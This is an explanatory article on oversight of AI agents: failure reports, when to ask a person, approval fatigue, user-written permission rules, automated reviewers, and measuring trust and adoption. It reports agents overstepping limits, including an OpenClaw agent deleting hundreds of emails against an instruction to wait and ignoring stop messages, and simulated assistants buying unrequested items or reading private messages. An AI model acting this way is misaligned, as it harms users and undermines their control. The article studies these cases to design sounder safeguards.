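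An apology or explanation doesn't change the agent, so any trust it restores may not be deserved. By contrast, Replit changed what the agent could damage when it separated the databases.

There is fairly good evidence that admitting failure immediately lowers users' trust. A possible benefit is that users later become better at judging when to trust the system, and an experiment on language models suggests that some of this benefit can also come immediately. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI system's help. When the system wrote phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that expressions of uncertainty reduce overreliance.

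The later benefit is more speculative, at least for agents, because these experiments involved forecasts, robots and answers to questions, not months of delegated work. An improvement seems likely if the admissions are specific and match the agent's real weaknesses. If the agent reliably reports trouble with changed bank details, the bookkeeper can check those invoices and leave the ordinary ones alone. A general warning that the agent can make mistakes would lower trust in everything equally. Stated confidence helps only if an agent that reports being 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts this accuracy as part of reliability.

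### What a failure report should contain

A useful report gives the user enough information to limit the damage. Suppose the bank connection drops while the agent is paying the twenty-third invoice.

| The report should cover | Example |
|---|---|
| What failed | The bank connection dropped during payment 23 of 37, €2,150 to Dunn Print. The agent doesn't know whether the bank accepted it. |
| What has already changed | The agent sent 22 payments, which the bank confirmed. It recorded all 37 invoices in the accounts as paid, so 14 entries are wrong and one is uncertain. |
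| What can be undone | The agent can correct the accounts. It can't recall the 22 payments. |
| What the user must do | Check the bank's own list for the Dunn Print payment before restarting the run. |

The uncertain payment is the easiest item to leave out and probably the most important. If the report lists it as failed, the bookkeeper may pay Dunn Print twice, and if it lists it as completed, Dunn Print may never be paid. The correct status is "unknown" until somebody checks with the bank.

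Lemkin's experience shows that agents should be especially careful when reporting what can be undone. An agent that hasn't tested a rollback should say it doesn't know whether one will work, and link to the backup instructions. Users should avoid making further changes until they have checked whether a rollback is possible, because new work can complicate a recovery. An apology or an account of panic doesn't help anyone decide what to do next.

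Ordinary software can fill in much of the report from the tools' records, including which payments the bank confirmed and which entries changed. The model can then add the purpose of its actions and any uncertainty about them. This gives the model fewer chances to make false claims, and the user can still get a report if the agent crashes.

Even a well-designed failure report covers only failures that something detected, so it would miss the two duplicate payments.

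## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

A failure report comes after the damage. An agent can prevent some of that damage with a handoff, which means stopping before it acts and passing the decision, or the whole task, to a person. There are four kinds:

- With a **clarifying question**, the agent finds out what the user wants.
- With an **approval request**, it asks permission for a specific action.
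- With an **escalation**, it passes the decision to someone with knowledge the user lacks.
- With a **return of the task**, it gives up the work and a person takes over.

The person needs roughly the same kinds of information each time, though the details differ. The table uses cases from the invoice run.

| | Clarifying question | Approval request | Escalation to an expert | Return of the task |
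|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation** | One invoice is dated last month | Marsh Paper has a new bank account | A foreign invoice charges no sales tax | The bank rejects the agent's login |
| **Proposed action** | Leave the invoice out | Pay €4,180 to the new account | Record the invoice as tax-free | Stop after 22 payments |
| **Reason** | The instruction covers "this month's" invoices | The invoice gives the new account | The supplier is abroad | Two login attempts failed |
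| **Evidence** | The date on the invoice | The invoice, the stored account and the email | The invoice and the supplier's tax number | The bank's error message and list of payments |
| **Consequence** | The supplier waits another month | The money may go to a fraudster | The firm may owe tax | 15 suppliers remain unpaid |
| **Reversible?** | Yes, the firm can pay later | Probably not | Yes, until the firm files its tax return | The 22 payments are final |
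| **Alternatives** | Pay it now | Ring the supplier first | Hold it until the accountant answers | Renew the login or pay by hand |

Existing approval requests often leave out the consequence of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, approving a request to run "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code that file contains, even though the request looks routine. Similarly, a bookkeeper asked to approve "Edit supplier record 2207" couldn't tell from the request what would change.

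Salerno and colleagues recommend that when a person says no, tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the bookkeeper refuses the payment to Marsh Paper's new account, the agent should not try to pay that account with a different tool.

Escalation is worthwhile because the person asked to approve a request may not be able to judge it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that to approve effectively, a person must assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and earlier actions. They add that experts also rely on AI too much, especially slightly outside their own field. A bookkeeper, for example, might rely too much on AI when reviewing a foreign tax question.

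### A rule for asking

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being wrong and would then cause a loss *L*. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the interruption costs *c*, and the person catches a wrong action with probability *q*. Some wrong actions still get through, so the expected cost of asking is *c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. Asking is cheaper when

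*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the loss that asking can be expected to prevent. Here is the rule with assumed figures for two invoices.

| | Changed bank details | Routine invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the payment is wrong (*p*) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance the bookkeeper catches it (*q*) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss if it goes through (*L*) | €8,000 | €200 |
| Expected loss prevented (*p* × *q* × *L*) | €320 | €0.16 |
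| Cost of asking (*c*) | €5 | €5 |
| Ask? | Yes | No |

The loss on the changed account is about two months of payments to Marsh Paper, since next month's payment would probably go to the same account. The loss on a routine invoice is small because a genuine supplier usually returns an overpayment.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but rough estimates are enough to apply the rule. Asking about the changed account is worthwhile if at least about one in 1,280 such payments is wrong. A routine invoice would have to be wrong more than 3% of the time to justify the interruption.

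An agent can use the same calculation to choose whom to ask. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tax treatment is wrong, and the mistake would cost €1,000. The bookkeeper would catch 10% of such mistakes for €5 of time, and the accountant would catch 90% for €60. After subtracting the cost of their time, asking the bookkeeper saves €15 on average and asking the accountant saves €120.

The rule doesn't account for the chance that a person refuses a correct action, or for the harm a delay can cause. A more serious problem is that someone or something has to estimate *p*. The agent treated the two duplicate invoices as routine, so its own estimate gave it no reason to ask.

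*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) introduced the idea of weighing the benefit of asking a question against the interruption it causes. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked first or did nothing, depending on which option had the highest expected value. The values below are invented to show how this works.

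| | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If the probability is 50%, asking is worth 0.75 on average, compared with 0.60 for opening the calendar and 0.65 for doing nothing. With these values, LookOut would do nothing below about 38%, ask between 38% and 71%, and open the calendar above 71%.

LookOut's question was easy to answer because users know whether they want a meeting, so *q* in the simpler rule was close to 100%. It is also close to 100% for a good clarifying question. An approval request is harder to answer because the person has to spot any mistake and may miss it.

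Horvitz also treats interruptions as more disruptive when someone is concentrating on other work, so LookOut waited until the user had probably finished reading the message. If the user ignored its question, it withdrew. An invoice agent could similarly pay the ordinary invoices and ask about the doubtful ones together. If nobody answers, it should keep holding those payments.

### When to check during a long task

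In a long task, a mistake takes more work to fix the longer it goes unnoticed. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies where in a task users should check for mistakes.

The researchers first watched eight people deal with mistakes by existing agents. People usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the history from the start to find the first wrong step. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

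The researchers turned this pattern into a model. For each possible gap between two checks, it adds up the time needed to check the result and, if there is an error, to find it and redo the work from there. It weights each of these times by how likely it is to be needed. Checking more often takes more time but leaves less work to search and redo after an error. The program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

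In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. They supervised each kind of task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end.

| | Result with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Average time per task | 229 seconds, compared with 265 (13.54% less) |
| When the error came early | About 29% less time |
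| When it came in the middle | About 2% less |
| When it came late | 4.5% more |
| People who preferred them | 39 of 48 (81%) |

Each check also took 38% less time, because people only had to consider the most recent steps.

The time saved probably depends on how unreliable the agent was. The researchers assumed a success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step over 8 to 16 steps, so the agent would complete only about a third of tasks without a mistake. The comparison also seems to cover only tasks that contained an error. An agent that rarely fails would need fewer checks, and they would save less time. People were also unreliable judges of when to check. Many considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although the agent often failed at it.

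The model's biggest limitation for an invoice agent is that it accounts only for time. A late error does little harm in a cooking game, but the last step of the invoice run sends the money. The results support asking early which invoices "this month" covers, because a misunderstanding there affects the whole run. But the agent has to ask about Marsh Paper before the payment, even if a mistake would leave it little work to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include compulsory checks before high-stakes actions.

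### Approval fatigue

The rule for asking assumed that the bookkeeper catches 80% of wrong payments. That is optimistic for someone who has already approved dozens of requests, because people who keep approving harmless actions stop paying close attention, a problem called approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic page, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Most of these requests are probably for safe commands, so the high rates don't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are evidently willing to say no when a request seems worth reading.

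Anthropic also reports an experiment that measures *q* more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

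The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so people protecting their own files may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing these requests. Even so, a rate of 17% early in a session suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem and that many people weren't reading carefully to begin with.

The next table applies these rates to the changed account and to a borderline case, an invoice slightly above the amount on its purchase order. The borderline case has an assumed 2% chance of a mistake that would cost €400.

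| Chance of catching a mistake | Loss prevented, changed account | Loss prevented, borderline invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | €320 | €6.40 |
| 17% | €68 | €1.36 |
| 5% | €20 | €0.40 |

If each request costs €5, the agent should ask about the changed account even when the bookkeeper is barely reading, but it should ask about the borderline invoice only if the bookkeeper is alert.

Unnecessary requests also make important ones less effective by using up the person's attention. Asking about all 34 ordinary invoices would cost €170 in time and prevent about €5 in losses. If it also made the bookkeeper half as likely to notice the problem with Marsh Paper, it would cost another €160 in lost protection.

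In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simulation to show that asking a person about more actions can make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then its reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the system asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones.

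These results follow from the assumption that the reviewer gets tired, and Turan did not test real people. The percentages are also high because the test actions were deliberately difficult. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption, though real reviewers seem to start well below perfect.

Some people avoid the problem by turning off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 of 290 reports.

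### Do users' own rules work better?

A user who sets a rule in advance shouldn't have to make the same decision again. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan tested whether such rules protect people. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. In a session of about 11 minutes, each supervised an assistant as it sorted email and arranged a trip over a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

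One group of 34 people allowed or refused each action. Another 44 had automated review. A model had already allowed 8 harmless actions, and the participant decided on the other 10, which included all 7 cases of overreach. The remaining 35 set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

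| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people's own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

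Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision to be made case by case. The 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through, while "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore personally approved most of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

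"Ask" was understandably popular, because in three of the categories "allow" would have permitted some overreach and "never" would have blocked something useful. The "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. Every action in the private information category was overreach, yet 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask" for it, presumably because they couldn't know in advance that "never" wouldn't block anything useful.

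People's frequent use of "ask" does not fully explain the weaker protection. People in the per-action group also decided every case themselves, but they refused more often. If the people with rules had approved requests at the same rate as the per-action group, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, and the difference between the groups would have disappeared.

Fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference, because the people with rules saw fewer requests. Anyone who chose "never" for private information saw no requests about it, so those who did see them may have been more permissive to start with, which may explain some of the difference. But it can't explain all of it. For spending money, 31 of the 35 people with rules chose "ask", and 19 of those 31 approved travel insurance that nobody had requested, compared with 12 of 34 people in the per-action group.

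Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the system was already protecting them, but Yan did not ask participants why they approved each action. Participants' earlier answers also weren't firm commitments. In 56 cases, participants were asked to approve a kind of action that they had said, before the experiment, the assistant should never take on its own. They approved 24 of these requests.

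The experiment also can't show that writing one's own rules caused the worse protection. The three groups differed in who made the decisions, when they made them and how broad each decision was, so Yan compares whole designs rather than single features. More specific rules might have worked better. Recruitment was not fully random, because Yan later added participants only to the rules group. The gap was larger in the original random sample, at 25.0 points, but that sample had only 16 people in the rules group.

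How much harm the approvals would have done is also debatable. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the user would have welcomed it. In the per-action group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant ring the airport to confirm the flight, which may have been sensible. Reading private messages is more clearly overreach, and 17 of the 23 people whose rules led the assistant to ask permission for it approved.

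Participants reported high control under all three designs. Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence of protection.

Yan suggests showing people examples of the requests an "ask" rule will produce, and helping them turn repeated answers into narrower rules. For example, the system could allow messages to familiar recipients but still ask about new recipients. The bookkeeper could likewise decide in advance to allow payments under €5,000 to accounts the firm has paid before, and to forbid any payment to an account that changed during the run.

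### Automated review

Developers have responded to approval fatigue by giving most of these decisions to another model. Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar system at Cursor, which also makes a coding agent.

In the first version of Anthropic's system, fixed rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading files. A model checks riskier actions before they run. It first gives a quick yes or no, and reasons at greater length only if that answer is to block. In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In the later experiment with paid testers, automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

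An automated check takes very little effort to run, so by the rule for asking, it is worth running on almost every action that could do harm. The bookkeeper can then focus on the few cases that need their attention. But even when the check flags the right cases, a person may still make the wrong decision. In Yan's experiment, automated review referred all seven cases of overreach to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them.

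The drawback is that users don't see the actions the reviewer allows and may not see the ones it blocks. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and sends its explanation to the agent, which can often find another way. Only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. Having few interruptions is convenient, but a bookkeeper would want to know that the agent had tried to send the payment list to the wrong supplier, even if the reviewer stopped it. Anthropic's system brings in a person after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

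The reviewer doesn't see everything either. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also hides what the tools return, since a document might contain planted instructions, so the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. In the invoice run, the reviewer would see that the agent was trying to change Marsh Paper's account and that the bookkeeper had only asked the agent to pay the invoices. It would not see the email announcing the change.

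In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An instruction to "pay this month's invoices" could cause the same confusion, because it is unclear whether that lets the agent update a supplier's account. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

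### Why a written instruction is not an enforced limit

A user can also tell an agent to ask first. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to a large personal inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent deleted hundreds of emails without waiting for her approval.

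The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software compressed the earlier conversation, and according to Yue, the agent lost the instruction in the process. The agent still had its main task and carried on.

Yue twice told the agent to stop, in different words, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Neither message worked, so Yue had to run to the computer and shut down the processes by hand. Commenters pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in command that responds to a plain "stop", but Yue's messages evidently did not trigger it.

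Yan cites this incident as an example of an instruction that was not an enforced boundary. An instruction is text in the model's context that makes some actions less likely, but the model may misread it, give it too little weight or lose it. After the deletion, the agent apologised and saved the request to its memory as a "hard rule". That rule would survive the next compression, but it would still be text, and the agent could still delete emails.

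An enforced limit works outside the model. Yue's agent could have had permission to read and label emails but not delete them. For the invoice agent, the payment software could hold any payment to a changed account until the bookkeeper confirms it on a screen that the agent can't operate. Even if the agent forgot the rule, the money would stay in the firm's account. A stop button must also work outside the model, because an agent that is ignoring instructions may ignore "stop" as well.

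Software can enforce a limit only if it can identify the actions the limit covers. Yan built a prototype that used a model to sort tools into categories from their descriptions. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the prototype let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A changed bank account is easier to detect because ordinary software can compare the two account numbers.

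## How are trust and adoption measured?

A firm can measure how much a bookkeeper trusts its AI agent by asking the bookkeeper or by observing what the bookkeeper does. Most published figures come from one of these two methods. Neither shows whether the bookkeeper trusts the agent to the right degree unless someone also knows which of the agent's actions were right.

### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000, for automated systems in general. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

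The scale has a weak foundation because it is unclear whether anyone tested its statements when it was developed. According to *Trust in Automation*, an expert review of the scale in the HRI Scale Database, the developers tested single words and did not report how they turned these into statements.

A bigger problem is that trust and distrust are combined into a single score. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) had 1,485 people observe and rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The ratings fitted better as two separate attitudes, which a person can hold at the same time, than as one line running from distrust to trust. A bookkeeper might trust the agent completely with ordinary invoices and be very wary of what it does with changed bank details. If this bookkeeper rated all 12 statements 7, the average would be 4.5. A new colleague with no opinion of the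 agent might rate them all 1, for an average of 3.5. Both scores are near the middle of the scale, and neither describes the person well.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found two groups of answers, but suggests that the reversed statements may have produced the split. In its experiments, people read short descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant, that worked either well or badly. Trust scores were clearly higher for the better systems, and the paper concludes that the scale is valid for AI.

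The paper also offers a version with three statements, because 12 are too many to answer after every task. The three cover confidence, reliability and trust ("I can trust the AI assistant"). A bookkeeper could answer them after each invoice run, which would show how trust changes after an error. None of them is specifically about integrity, meaning whether the system acts fairly and in line with the user's goals. Participants still gave lower scores on the short version when the description showed an assistant with poor integrity, but they had just read about its misconduct. A bookkeeper who doesn't know that the agent opened the owner's salary correspondence has no reason to give it a lower score.

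### Do the answers predict behaviour?

In the same experiments, trust scores were good predictors of whether people intended to use a system. But the systems were imaginary, and people reported their trust and their intentions in one sitting. The paper notes that people do not always act as they intend.

The link is weaker when researchers observe what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated how much they relied on an AI system and made decisions with its advice. The ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the advice, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the system less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. A low score may therefore come from someone who checks the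 evidence, which is what the firm wants. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues note in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that designers routinely treat trust as a goal even though it may not perfectly predict reliance.

### What behaviour can show

An agent's logs make it possible to study behaviour without asking anyone, but most counts have more than one explanation.

| Behaviour | What the firm can count | What it might mean | What else it might mean |
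|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Share of invoices the bookkeeper gives to the agent | The bookkeeper trusts it | The owner insists on it |
| Approval | Share of requests the bookkeeper accepts | The bookkeeper trusts the proposed payments | The bookkeeper has stopped reading them |
| Interruption | Runs the bookkeeper stops midway | The bookkeeper is watching closely | The agent is slow |
| Checking | How often the bookkeeper opens an invoice before approving it | The bookkeeper has doubts | Company policy requires it |
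| Correction | Entries the bookkeeper changes afterwards | The agent makes many errors | The bookkeeper is good at finding them |

The last row is the most awkward one. A month without corrections could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that nobody looked.

### Do experienced users trust an agent more?

The largest set of behavioural data comes from the Claude Code section of Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. At the time, Claude Code asked before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

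More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring and says the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust".

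That is plausible, but several other explanations fit the same numbers, and Anthropic mentions two of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the change may also just be people adjusting the settings to their taste, since the product started with approval switched on.

Selection could also explain part of the rise in auto-approval. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was a very heavy user, averaging about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably left long before that point. Suppose 100 people start, of whom 20 always use auto-approval and 80 never do, and all have the same number of sessions. If 18 of the first group and 27 of the second stay, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

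Some users may also switch to auto-approval because they are tired of clicking, rather than because they trust the system more. In Anthropic's later experiment, paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

The rise in interruptions is harder to attribute to fatigue, but it may come partly from the switch to auto-approval. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing one. With auto-approval on, the user has to interrupt to make the same correction, so users might not be correcting the agent more overall. Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help.

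Some growth in trust may have been justified. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users.

The study also shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Anthropic reports that its agent is working autonomously for longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length did nearly double, from under 25 minutes to over 45, but only about one turn in a thousand lasts that long. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed.

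I think the data shows that heavy users of a coding agent approve fewer individual steps but still intervene. It can't show whether they intervene at the right moments, because Anthropic did not compare the interruptions with the agent's errors. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to test and review, so the same shift may be slower or look different in other fields.

### Counting right and wrong approvals

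Measuring whether reliance is appropriate requires sorting the agent's actions into right and wrong ones before counting approvals. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 90 right and 10 wrong. The first bookkeeper approves 88 of the right actions and 8 of the wrong ones. The table compares the first bookkeeper with a more careful one and with someone who approves everything.

| | First bookkeeper | Careful bookkeeper | Approves everything |
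|---|---|---|---|
| Right actions approved | 88 of 90 | 84 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Wrong actions approved | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Approval rate | 96% | 86% | 100% |
| Errors caught | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 92% | 90% |

An approval rate doesn't show whether users catch an agent's errors. The first bookkeeper approves 96% of requests, which is close to the 90% that the agent gets right, but catches only 2 of the 10 errors. The share of correct decisions is not much more informative, since the first bookkeeper does no better on it than someone who approves every request without reading it. The bookkeepers differ far more when the cost of each error is counted. If a wrong payment costs €1,000 and refusing a right one costs €5, the first bookkeeper's decisions cost the firm €8,010 and the careful bookkeeper's cost €2,030.

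Researchers measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept, and underreliance as the share of right advice that they reject. The first bookkeeper's overreliance is 80% and her underreliance is about 2%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that aimed to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance.

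A single score that combines accepting correct advice with overriding wrong advice can hide whether people catch the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no sign that people got better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to be reliable.

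The firm can't calculate any of this from its logs alone, because the logs don't show which payments were wrong. It could have a second person check a random sample of approved actions. In the example, checking 20 of the first bookkeeper's 96 approvals would turn up one or two of the 8 errors on average. If the agent made one mistake in a thousand actions, a sample that small would almost always contain no errors. Planting errors, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, is more efficient. But the result depends on how well the firm imitates real errors, since planted ones may be easier or harder to spot.

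### What would the user have decided alone?

The example leaves open whether the agent misled the first bookkeeper or whether they would have made the same mistakes alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by having people decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. They use only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

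- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of wrong first decisions that people correct after receiving right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of right first decisions that people keep after receiving wrong advice.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of the advice would score 1 on each.

Suppose the first bookkeeper had decided on all 100 actions before seeing what the agent proposed.

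| | Agent is right (90) | Agent is wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper's first decision is right | 78, keeps all 78 | 6, keeps 2 |
| Bookkeeper's first decision is wrong | 12, corrects 10 | 4, corrects none |

Relative AI reliance is 10 out of 12 (83%), and relative self-reliance is 2 out of 6 (33%). In four of the eight wrong actions that the bookkeeper approved, the bookkeeper had first decided correctly and then switched to the agent's proposal. In the other four, the proposal matched a mistake the bookkeeper had already made. The firm might prevent the first kind of error by changing how the agent presents its proposals, and the second by training the bookkeeper.

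Schemmer and colleagues also require that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone before reliance counts as appropriate. Here the bookkeeper alone makes 84 correct decisions and the agent alone makes 90. Together they also make 90, one too few to meet the requirement.

This stricter method can detect changes that a questionnaire misses. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI system that was wrong on half of the selected reviews. Some people also saw an explanation showing which words had influenced the system. Their relative AI reliance was 38.9%, compared with 29.6% for the others, while relative self-reliance was about the same in both groups (69.5% and 71.9%). Average trust ratings were also almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

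It is less clear how to apply the method to agents. In the research that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the person receives advice and always makes the final decision. Also, 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants. An agent may act without giving anyone a chance to decide. If the bookkeeper had to decide on every invoice first, there would be little point in having the agent, so a firm could only do this for a sample. The bookkeeper also has no first decision to compare with when the agent does something they had not considered, such as editing a supplier's record. The method also can't count a step the agent left out, such as the missing search for earlier payments.

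### What counts as adoption?

Companies often cite adoption as evidence of trust, but "adoption" can refer to several different measures. Suppose a firm buys an agent for its 100 employees.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts opened | People who have access | 100 |
| Any use | People who have tried the agent | 60 |
| Regular use | People who use it every week | 30 |
| Retention | People who still use it after six months | 20 |
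| Work delegated | Share of suitable tasks that those 20 people give it | 25% |
| Autonomy granted | People who let it act without approval | 5 |

A firm could truthfully report an adoption rate of 100% or 5%, depending on how it defines adoption. A growing number of users doesn't show that people keep using the system, because new users can outnumber those who leave.

Large workforce surveys mostly cover the first three measures, and their questions are about AI in general. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports results from Gallup's survey of US employees for the second quarter of 2026. In that survey, 47% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools, 52% used AI in their own role, 30% used it at least a few times a week, and 15% used it daily. By August the last two figures were 32% and 16%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).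 These figures include people who only ask a chatbot to improve an email, so they are a poor guide to how many people delegate work to agents.

The best recent figures on agents come from *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals by Stack Overflow, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers. In it, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system.

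Agent use may have grown less than it appears. The 2025 survey had more than 49,000 respondents, and the two groups may not be comparable. The share of people who used no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%, which is odd in a year when agent use nearly doubled and suggests that the groups differ. Random sampling error on 1,100 answers would be only about 3 percentage points, too small to explain the increase in agent use, but a different mix of respondents could explain some of it.

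Intensity of use is another measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is half of a normal working week, which suggests that people who keep using a coding agent build much of their work around it. The figure doesn't measure how much of the agent's work they check.

### Does trust explain adoption?

Davis's *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989) set out the technology acceptance model, the best-known account of why people adopt a technology. The model explains adoption through perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, and does not include trust. Perceived usefulness is how strongly a person believes that a system would improve their job performance. Perceived ease of use is how strongly they believe that using it would be free of effort. According to the model,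 both make people more willing to use a system, and ease of use also has an indirect effect because it makes the system seem more useful.

Davis asked 152 users of office software how useful and how easy to use they found it. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with current use in one study and 0.85 with expected future use in another. For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. People reported their own use, so these correlations have some of the same weaknesses as trust questionnaires.

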